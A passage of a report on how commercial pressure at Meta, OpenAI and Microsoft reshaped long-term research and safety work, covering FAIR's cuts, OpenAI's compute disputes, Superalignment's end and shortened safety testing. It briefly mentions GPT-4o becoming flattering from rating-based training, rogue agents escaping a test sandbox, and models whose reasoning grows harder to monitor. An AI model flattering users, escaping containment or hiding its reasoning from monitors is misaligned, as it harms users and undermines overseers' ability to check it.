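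According to heise's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson replied that research was one of the main pillars of MSL and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The six people had not quite alleged that Meta had done so, and a review can cause delay and uncertainty without blocking any papers. Nobody has described a fixed waiting period at Meta like the six-month embargo at Google DeepMind. The effect of Meta's review depends on how long it takes and how often it ends in refusal, and neither is public.

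The rule mattered more at FAIR than it would have at most company labs. LeCun had used the freedom to publish to recruit scientists, and FAIR had promised open research in its founding mission statement. Researchers who had joined on those terms could see even a mild review as a broken promise.

### The October 2025 cuts

On 22 October 2025 Wang told staff that Meta would cut roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. RTÉ's *Meta cutting hundreds of roles in AI unit* reports that Meta confirmed the cuts would affect FAIR, product-related AI and infrastructure. The cuts did not affect TBD Lab, which continued hiring.

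Wang said that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and that each person would have "more scope and impact". Meta had concluded that its older AI teams were too bureaucratic, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), and Zuckerberg had worried for months that they weren't producing the breakthroughs or the performance he needed. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that the AI unit had become "bloated".

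With the October layoffs, Meta was moving its spending from people it already employed to people it thought more likely to beat OpenAI and Google. Saving money can't have been the main purpose, because Meta had just offered individual researchers pay packages larger than the annual budgets of many university departments, and Wang told staff that the cuts did not signal "any decrease in investment". The layoffs of 2022 and 2023, by contrast, came when Meta was shrinking as a whole.

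Meta did not say how many of the 600 jobs were at FAIR. The New York Times reported that the cuts fell mostly on the laboratory, according to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*. If "mostly" means more than half, FAIR would have lost over 300 positions, close to a third of the roughly 1,000 staff the Financial Times had reported earlier in the year. Buntz reports that MSL had just under 3,000 people after the cuts, so it had about 3,600 before them. If Meta had spread the cuts evenly across MSL, FAIR would have lost about 170 positions.

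These figures are rough. FAIR had probably changed in size since the spring, and the statement about its share is second-hand. An official California notice placed at least 318 of the layoffs at Meta's Menlo Park headquarters but did not list them by team. Some of those laid off may have stayed at Meta, because Wang expected most to find other jobs there, though they lost access to its internal systems immediately. Even so, the layoffs likely affected FAIR well out of proportion to its size.

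Tian's case shows that even someone who had led research at FAIR for years could lose his job. He had questioned whether the scaling laws then in use, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, would continue to hold. Meta was about to spend enormous sums on the assumption that larger training runs would pay off. There is no evidence that the company dismissed him for this opinion, but a laboratory that keeps such sceptics is more useful if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

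### LeCun leaves

In November 2025 several outlets reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and start a company. He had run or guided FAIR for twelve years. The reports gave several reasons, most of which concerned events of the previous five months.

LeCun had less authority than before. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, but now reported to Wang, whose experience was in supplying data. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun considered stepping down in September, partly because of Zhao's appointment as chief scientist and the new review of papers; Meta then made cuts to his laboratory.

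LeCun also disagreed with Zuckerberg about the science. He considers LLMs useful but thinks they will never reason and plan as people do, and *Meta's star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* describes him as increasingly at odds with Zuckerberg's talk of superintelligence. Zuckerberg had told his teams to put market-ready products ahead of slower work toward scientific breakthroughs, according to eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup*.

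At a conference in July 2026, LeCun said he had left to build world models because he thought LLMs were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). This reason is compatible with the grievances and probably mattered more than any of them. Once Wang had made FAIR a supplier of ideas to TBD Lab, LeCun's laboratory was helping to develop a type of model that he expected to fail. He might have put up with a younger boss or a slower approval process if the research had taken the direction he wanted.

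LeCun's new company, AMI, is named after advanced machine intelligence, which he had described in April 2025 as FAIR's new beginning. Within seven months he had evidently decided that he could not pursue it at Meta, or could pursue it better elsewhere. That makes his earlier reassurance to Goldman hard to rely on, even if he believed it at the time. It does not show that Meta was wrong. LeCun had a company to promote by 2026, and Zuckerberg could reasonably answer that TBD Lab was also pursuing an ambitious scientific goal, by the method most of the industry believed in. Still, Meta had employed one of that method's best-known critics and given him a laboratory, which had let it back both approaches for about a decade.

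### FAIR and Muse in 2026

FAIR still exists, and in June 2026 Fergus was its head and Meta was adding to it. That month the company hired three founders of Virtue AI, a startup that sells security tools for AI systems, and some of their team. One of them, founder Sanmi Koyejo, was to report to Fergus, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

Another, Dawn Song, became vice president of AI research. Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, known for her work on AI security. She did not take over FAIR, although headlines called her Meta's new AI research chief. She is the most senior person at Meta with "AI research" in her title, but she works on the product side of the organisation and reports to Nat Friedman. Friedman, an investor who once ran the software platform GitHub, was put in charge of products and applied research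 by Wang in 2025.

Song's stated priorities suit that position. Shortly before joining, she said the next frontier would be agents that can do "economically valuable" work in many real-world fields, and that the aim was to help people work better, not replace them (Chow, 2026, in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). The Berkeley centre she co-directs had just published a test of such agents with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 industries. She considers many other benchmarks irrelevant when companies are struggling to show a return on AI, according to Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. She also said she would help shape Meta's work on safety and security.

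Song was giving her own view of the field and had not yet started the job, so her remarks are not a research plan for Meta. Parts of AI security are also hard enough to occupy researchers for many years. But FAIR used to invite researchers to choose their own subjects, while the agents Song described, which do paid work today, are by definition close to products.

It is hard to tell how large FAIR is now. In May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, around 10% of its workforce, and a source said the company was moving another 7,000 to teams focused on AI projects. Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say which teams were growing or shrinking. The reorganisation could have enlarged FAIR or reduced it further.

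Some of Meta's earlier open research is still in use. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (July 2026) describes how researchers at the University of Pittsburgh were using SAM and DINO, two freely available vision models from FAIR, in assistive robotics. SAM picks out the objects in an image, and DINO learns to recognise visual features without human-labelled training images. This use shows the value of FAIR's past releases, but it doesn't show what the laboratory is working on now.

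Meta's main effort has gone into Muse. It launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and people downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. In October it released Muse Wonder, the first MSL model that Meta considers among the most capable in the industry. Witman reports that Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, warned Wang at the end of 2025 that if the model failed, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

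Muse Wonder is good evidence that Wang's reorganisation achieved its immediate aim. Eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta was again competing with the strongest developers, with a newly recruited team. FAIR's contribution is less clear. Wang had said that its ideas would go into the large training runs, and some may have, but outsiders have little way of tracing the ideas in a finished model to particular researchers. Li's warning helps explain why Meta gave so much to TBD Lab. An executive who has heard that a single model must succeed will find it difficult to reserve chips for a project that might be useful in 2035.

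### The case for laboratories that serve products

Some of FAIR's former colleagues think Meta made the right choice. The bluntest is Erik Meijer, who led the Probability team that Meta dismissed in 2022. He stayed at Meta for a time, working in the organisation behind PyTorch. Meijer told Goldman that he was "never a fan" of separate research divisions in companies like Meta. He thinks an industrial laboratory should work closely with product teams, so that each learns quickly from the other, and that companies that want fundamental research should give universities money "with no strings attached".

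Past examples support Meijer's first point. PyTorch succeeded because thousands of people used it and reported its problems, and Google's researchers invented the transformer while working on translation. Researchers who never see a product may also spend years on a problem that nobody has. Meijer lost his own research team, so he can't be defending the policy because it benefited him.

His proposal for universities is weaker. Universities can no longer afford the largest AI experiments, so Meta would have to give them very large sums to replace what FAIR could do, and nothing obliges a company that cuts its laboratory to pass on the savings. Meta would also lose its in-house experts. When it needed people who already knew how to train a language model in early 2023, it found them in its own research division.

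William Falcon, who now runs the software company Lightning AI, makes a milder argument. He is nostalgic about FAIR's honeymoon period but thinks a return to building products is a "natural evolution". On this view, FAIR was an exception because companies funded open-ended research while they waited to see what deep learning was good for, and had less reason to fund it once they knew.

Investors seem to accept this. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, said in 2025 that he liked Meta's prospects partly because it "isn't as dependent on the research end of its business" and was using AI to attract more daily users. *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025), which quotes Newman, described the whole effort as an extension of Meta's product business, since nearly all of the company's revenue comes from advertising. Mike Proulx of Forrester, another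 research firm, disagreed with that emphasis because he thought Meta really was trying to build the most powerful models and that superintelligence gave it a clear goal.

Llama 4 is a problem for both Meijer's and Falcon's arguments. A product organisation built it with far more money than FAIR had for the first Llama, and the result was bad enough that Zuckerberg started again. Closeness to products was evidently not enough. But one poor model doesn't refute the argument, especially as many of the people who understood Llama best had already left. Muse Wonder also suggests that a team with an urgent commercial task can do excellent technical work.

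One former FAIR researcher told Goldman that the industry alternates between exploitation, or getting the most out of a method that already works, and exploration, or looking for the next one. "It's time for exploitation, but exploration will come back very soon," he said. He expected companies to keep their blue-sky teams for that reason, and did not think FAIR would disappear. FAIR did survive, but six months after he spoke Meta dismissed hundreds of people from its AI teams, many of them at FAIR, and soon afterwards LeCun left to look for the next method himself. If exploration does come back, Meta may have to spend heavily to hire researchers for it again.

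## OpenAI and Microsoft: the same pressure on the companies behind ChatGPT

OpenAI was racing Google long before it released ChatGPT. Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI largely because they wanted to develop AGI before Google and Demis Hassabis did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. They set it up as a nonprofit laboratory, free from the need to make money. By late 2025, investors valued it at $500 billion, and Google was catching up.

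OpenAI's research had narrowed before ChatGPT existed. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, published by The Transcript Desk, is an interview from about March 2026 with Jakub Pachocki, who joined OpenAI in early 2017. He remembered a very academic lab that pursued many ideas without much focus on scaling them up. After the first GPT models, OpenAI started buying huge computers and judging ideas by whether they would scale. ChatGPT can't have caused that change, though it later gave the company a product to defend.

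### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote to staff (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, and to answer a wider range of questions. To free up people, OpenAI would postpone Pulse, a personal assistant, along with its plans for advertising and for shopping and health agents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for eight weeks.

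In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) interpreted the memo as Altman taking sides in a dispute within the company between popularity with consumers and "research greatness". But nearly all the delayed projects were products, and of those named, only Sora had much claim to be research. In *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) describe several of them as revenue sources OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. Google's code red of 2022 had taken people out of a research division, whereas OpenAI's mainly delayed revenue to protect its most important product.

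The memo is more direct evidence of how OpenAI measured progress. Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Training on these ratings instead of professional assessments had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, so flattering that critics said it had worsened some users' mental health. Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the problem. The same training had also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase in daily use. A team that tracks daily use can see within days whether a change has worked, so it has little reason to try anything that takes years.

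Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red was a way to define priorities and "things that can be deprioritized". An employee who worked on ChatGPT welcomed it, telling Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, in mid-December, but Simo said it had been in development for months, so the code red can have added only a little to that work.

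OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January. It had already declared shorter ones over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, and in 2026 Simo used the term again about the need to catch up with Anthropic in tools for work, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. One eight-week code red is a minor interruption to a three-year project, but if they keep coming, the project's leader may have to argue several times to keep its people.

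OpenAI also had trouble with pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Google said that Gemini 3 owed part of its improvement to pre-training, which surprised many people in the industry who thought it could bring few further gains. Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than its earlier ones. In August 2026 Altman conceded that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026).

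By Altman's account, OpenAI had fallen behind in language-model research, the research closest to its main product. The obvious remedy was to give that work more chips and people, which left fewer for the company's other research.

### Chips for other kinds of research

In the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report from February, ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models had recently often been refused credits or given too few to test their ideas.

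Giving researchers only some of the chips they request can do as much harm as refusing the request. Many methods show their value only in large experiments, so a researcher with too few chips may get a disappointing result and have no evidence to support the next request.

People familiar with the matter said the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

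Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He had made a similar claim before the Financial Times report, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview published on the day of Altman's memo. He said there that exploration used more compute than training the finished models. Every month or two, he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects. The research staff numbered about 500.

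Chen's reply is stronger evidence than Meta's general assurances about FAIR, because he helps allocate the chips and made a specific claim about them. But much of what he told Core Memory is consistent with the complaints. He said the hardest decisions concerned projects "we just can't fund right now", and anything outside the core priorities had to be "clearly number two". He also said people were very creative about making backroom deals for chips, which fits one source's remark to the Financial Times that life outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

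Chen and the employees could all be right about the compute, because Chen's figure covers long-term research of every kind, while the employees were mostly complaining about the part that does not involve language models. OpenAI has not given the real numbers, but as an invented example, suppose it uses 60 of every 100 chips for research and the other 40 to train and run finished models. If 54 of the 60 go to research on language models, most of the compute goes to research, as Chen says, but everyone working on video, robots or a new kind of neural network has to share the remaining six.

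Pachocki has explained why the division might be uneven. OpenAI sets aside a large block of compute for the methods it thinks do most to make models generally more intelligent. He admitted that this isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, since they could speed up many smaller projects, but he thought it was easy to spread resources too thin. He and Chen ask whether they understand each method, whether it will scale and whether they can build on it later. An idea in its first year will often fail at least the second test, because nobody has had the chips to try it at scale.

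Pachocki also gave a reason for a shorter horizon that would apply even without competitors. He said research managers normally try not to worry too much about the quality of the current model, but OpenAI's models now do so much of the research that their quality helps determine its pace. Improving this year's model may therefore be the quickest way to make progress on long-term projects, many of which Pachocki said he had queued up. The argument is reasonable, but a manager could use it every year to postpone those projects.

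### Jerry Tworek and continual learning

The best-known departure was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who left in January 2026 after about seven years. He had led work on reasoning models, which reason through a problem in steps before answering. He said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". One was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows.

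People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more staff and compute, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and found OpenAI's existing language-model design more promising.

Asked later about researchers who had left to work on continual learning, Pachocki said he was "a little confused" by the movement, because language models could already learn from the examples and instructions in a prompt, and OpenAI was training them to do this better. He called continual learning "exactly what we are working toward". But a model that learns from a prompt does not change its internal settings, so it does not automatically keep the lesson for the next conversation. Tworek wants something closer to human learning, which has no separate training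 stage, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. The two men appear to use the same term for different things, so Pachocki's answer does not settle whether OpenAI should have funded Tworek's version.

A chief scientist has to turn down approaches he thinks will fail, and Pachocki might have turned this one down even if OpenAI had no competitors. Tworek himself gave several causes. He said companies always had to look strong to keep their users and justify the cost of their chips, and that all the major labs were improving the same transformer technology. He also blamed rigid teams, which make it hard to work across boundaries, and very high pay, which makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. Pay is high partly because the labs are competing for the same people.

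Tworek's earlier work shows that OpenAI could still back an unfashionable idea after ChatGPT's release. Chen recalled that existing training methods were working well and few people saw a need for anything else when OpenAI committed to reasoning, more than two years before late 2025. The result was o1, its first reasoning model, and competitors soon adopted the approach. But reasoning models are still language models, so this example doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated an equally unpopular idea for replacing language models.

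The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change of strategy, but neither is evidence that OpenAI refused chips to a long-term project. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT.

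Some investors think OpenAI can worry less about research. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage had shifted "from research to user behaviour", because hundreds of millions of people were in the habit of using ChatGPT. But Altman treated a better model from Google as an emergency, so he evidently did not want to rely on that habit.

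### Sora and OpenAI for Science

In 2026 Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, reviewed OpenAI's projects. According to New York Times reporting carried by DT Next, they decided to invest in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and to streamline parts of ChatGPT into a single desktop "super app". OpenAI was also building advertising products again, ending that part of the December delay.

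Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced in April that he was leaving, weeks after OpenAI said it planned to discontinue the service. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, left the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The Verge reports that Weil wrote that his group was being decentralised and its work was going to other research teams.

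In his farewell, Peebles thanked Altman, Chen and Pachocki for letting his team pursue ideas away from the company's main plan, although the company had just decided to end his project. He wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", meaning that a lab needs variety and shouldn't put everything into its most important project. He said Altman deeply understood this.

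Sora is a fairly strong example of work outside language models losing priority, because employees said before OpenAI dropped it that the company was giving it too few resources. But Sora was a consumer product as well as a research project, and generating video takes many chips, so OpenAI might have ended it because of cost alone. The change to the science group is harder to interpret, since its researchers could do the same work in other teams.

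### Mathematics without a product

OpenAI also did much work in 2026 that it could not sell. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch reported. Later that month its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

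No customer was waiting for these proofs, so they are good evidence for Chen's claim that OpenAI still pays for research with no immediate product. They also make it hard to argue that the whole company had shifted to working on ChatGPT.

But mathematics had a practical use inside OpenAI. Pachocki called it a "North Star" for developing reasoning models, because researchers can make a problem as hard as they like and still tell whether the answer is right. Judging whether software is good is much harder. He also believes that mathematical reasoning skills carry over to AI research, which OpenAI hopes to automate. The company was aiming for a system that could do a research intern's work by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

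Much of the mathematics also needed little separate organisation. Earlier in 2026, a group of mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists released First Proof, a set of unpublished problems from their own work, with a one-week deadline. Pachocki said James Lee, who was then in charge of training a new model, simply began giving it the problems by hand. One came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said the model produced ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

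The expensive part was therefore a general model, which OpenAI had commercial reasons to build anyway. A product company can support basic research in mathematics much more easily than DeepMind could support AlphaFold, because a model that reasons better can also write better code for paying customers. This does not resolve Tworek's complaint, since he wanted chips for a different way of learning. If anything, the proofs strengthen Pachocki's side of their dispute, because the method he preferred kept producing results.

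Pachocki said in the spring that OpenAI was changing its priorities and was now "very focused" on making its next models useful in the real world. The largest mathematical results came after that, so the change did not stop the work on mathematics.

### Microsoft Research after 2022

Microsoft had less need than Google or Meta to turn its researchers into a language-model team, because its investment in OpenAI gave it access to some of the best models. There is little public evidence about what happened to Microsoft Research, its long-established research division, after ChatGPT's release, including whether the division's share of Microsoft's compute rose or fell.

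The division's managers describe giving researchers a great deal of freedom. In Analyse Asia's 2025 interview *How Microsoft Research Balances Exploration and Impact Globally with Doug Burger*, Burger, who runs the core laboratories, said that neither he nor his boss could tell a researcher what to work on. He said researchers could spend "5, 10, 15 years" on an important problem if they wanted to. He also said that the division published most of its work, about 80% of it with academics, and had opened several regional laboratories in the previous five years, most recently in Singapore. According to Microsoft's profile page *Doug Burger*, the core laboratories have over 700 staff.

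Burger was promoting a new laboratory and did not discuss chips. A researcher may be free to choose any topic but still be unable to get the compute for it, as OpenAI's employees complained. The division's publications give his account some independent support. Microsoft reports that in February 2026 the division's researchers described in *Nature* a way to store data in glass for 10,000 years. That work has little to do with chatbots, though a paper published in 2026 may reflect decisions managers made years earlier.

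The clearest change came in March 2026, when Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research from Peter Lee, who had led it since September 2022. Tsyganskiy also remained head of information security for the whole company. According to GeekWire, he called foundational research essential but said it was equally important to turn advances into "real-world impact". Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which covers physics, biology and medicine, and said he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work. Appointing an executive who also has an operational job could bring the laboratories closer to products, or it could change little, since he presumably has less time to intervene in their work.

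Microsoft put its own work on large models in a separate organisation. In 2024 it announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, and several colleagues from his startup Inflection to work on consumer AI. In March 2026 it narrowed Suleyman's role to building its most advanced models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, promised this group "the talent and compute to build models that have real product impact" in Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. He wanted the models to reduce Microsoft's costs, serve business customers and achieve research breakthroughs.

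Nadella did not say where the chips would come from. If Microsoft bought more of them for Suleyman, Microsoft Research may have lost nothing, but if the two groups share a supply, its researchers could have to compete for chips, as FAIR did with GenAI at Meta. So far, Microsoft appears to have added a product-focused laboratory, and there is no good evidence that it dismantled its old one.

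## Safety research and safety testing

### Three teams that companies broke up

Microsoft seems to have left its main research division intact after ChatGPT's launch, but in March 2023 it laid off the last members of its ethics and society team. The newsletter Platformer reported the layoffs, which were part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs. The team had helped product designers apply Microsoft's responsible AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven.

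According to Platformer, Microsoft vice president John Montgomery told the safety team after the reorganisation that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. This is unusually direct evidence that the team lost people because of the rush to release the models, since an executive was explaining the decision to his own staff. But Microsoft made the larger cut a month before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's success can't explain it.

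Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had added responsible AI staff there and in its product teams.

In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, which had existed since 2019 and looked for problems such as bias in the company's AI systems. Layoffs had shrunk the team earlier that year. The Information reported that most of the remaining members would join the generative-AI product group and that others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the reassigned staff would continue to support such work across the company.

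Microsoft and Meta were relying more on safety staff inside the groups that build products. Google had gone further during its code red, when it put some Trust and Safety staff to work on the products. Safety staff who work beside engineers can catch problems while they are still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may write advice that nobody reads. But they report to managers with launch dates, which makes it harder to recommend a delay. A separate team doesn't guarantee caution either, since Google launched Bard after its own reviewers had judged it unready.

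OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. This was long-horizon research because no such systems existed. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided anywhere near the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

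The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company had quadrupled its compute by 2025, the promised amount would have been only 5% of the total. OpenAI also had not made clear whether the team would receive its share every year or gradually over four years. Fortune reported that the team did not get the promised compute even under a modest reading of the pledge.

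OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its wider research effort, and it put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and did not dispute his complaint about compute. The argument for spreading safety staff around the company is weaker here than at Microsoft or Meta, because a product team has an obvious use for someone who can stop a chatbot giving harmful answers, but not for someone studying systems that may be years away. Superalignment is therefore the clearest of these cases of long-horizon safety research losing out to products.

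### Testing before release

A company can postpone safety research without anyone outside noticing, but it has to test a model before releasing it. If the tests take an extra month, the release is delayed and competitors gain that time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. CNBC reports that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also had less time with o3 and the smaller o4-mini than with earlier OpenAI models. METR wrote that the limits on its evaluation prevented it from making "robust capability assessments".

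OpenAI did not let METR read the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering. When a model fails a dangerous task in a test, its reasoning may show whether it had no idea how to proceed or nearly succeeded and made a trivial mistake. A tester who sees only the failure could easily underestimate the model. OpenAI did share some of its own test results with METR, and told CNBC that it was trying out secure ways to give outside testers access to the reasoning.

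Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said tests took less time because the company had made them more effective and efficient. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had assigned more computing infrastructure and staff to testing and was paying for more outside experts.

This is plausible for automated tests, because a company with more chips can run thousands of questions at once and finish the same tests sooner. Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do this at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom Anthropic offers rewards for the same work. Anthropic met the goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. However, Anthropic judged its own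 success, and the system looks for one known kind of weakness.

Greater efficiency inside OpenAI doesn't help METR if METR receives a model late and can't see its reasoning. It also helps less with testers' search for dangers nobody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of o1 for dangerous capabilities, not the version it released. Heidecke told CNBC that the tested versions were near-final and that the later changes were too small to make the model much more capable, though he admitted that OpenAI should have explained this more clearly. Critics also cited the April 2025 release of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI published without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Both decisions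 are defensible, but they left OpenAI to decide for itself when a change was too minor to test or report.

At Google, the problem was mostly disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's limitations and safety test results. On 2 April the company wrote in a blog post that it tested its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities "prior to their release", and later removed those words. It published an incomplete card on 16 April and added the results of its dangerous capability tests on 28 April, nearly five weeks after the release.

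Google may well have done the tests on time and written them up late. It told CNBC at the start of April that the model card and a technical report were coming. But the edit to the blog post makes that explanation harder to accept, and for those five weeks people using the model could not check whether the tests had been done.

James White, chief technology officer of the security company CalypsoAI, told CNBC that newer models gave better answers but were easier to trick into helping with something harmful. CalypsoAI is paid to audit models, so he has an interest in saying this, but the company tests models from several developers and can compare them.

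Developers now have less freedom over what they publish. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. A reporting delay like the one after Gemini 2.5's release could now be illegal. Google also let outsiders examine Gemini 4 before its wider release.

Some outside testers have also gained better access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees, which is far more than METR had requested for testing o3. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and the White House had called for similar steps across the industry.

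Models' written reasoning has become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites both findings as reasons to study the models' internals directly. An evaluator with the access that METR wanted in 2025 might therefore learn less from that access today.

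### What companies publish about safety

The best count of published safety research suggests that companies gave safety a larger share of their papers than universities did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. The team found most of them by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI because OpenAlex leaves those out.

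The researchers then used an OpenAI language model to pick out papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts. It found 1,178, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories, including alignment, interpretability, ethics and bias, and testing. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a company with one author among many would not get full credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

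Most of the companies' safety papers dealt with alignment and with testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words related to high-risk uses and to problems that appear once people are using a model. They found 67 such papers from companies, about 4% of the companies' total, and 217 from universities, about 6% of theirs. The table gives their counts for six topics, rounded to whole papers.

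| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medical uses | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation and almost the same number on accuracy. This pattern is consistent with commercial interests shaping the companies' choice of topics, because customers notice false answers and stop paying, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. None of the papers covered the risk that users become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it.

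A keyword search can count too many papers or too few. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so the true number of safety papers on these subjects is smaller. But the search would also have missed a paper on persuasion that used a different word in its abstract. Universities, which have no product to protect, gave these topics only slightly more of their attention than companies did. One likely reason is that they can't see how people use the models. Companies hold the records of conversations and failures, and Strauss and colleagues point out that publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits.

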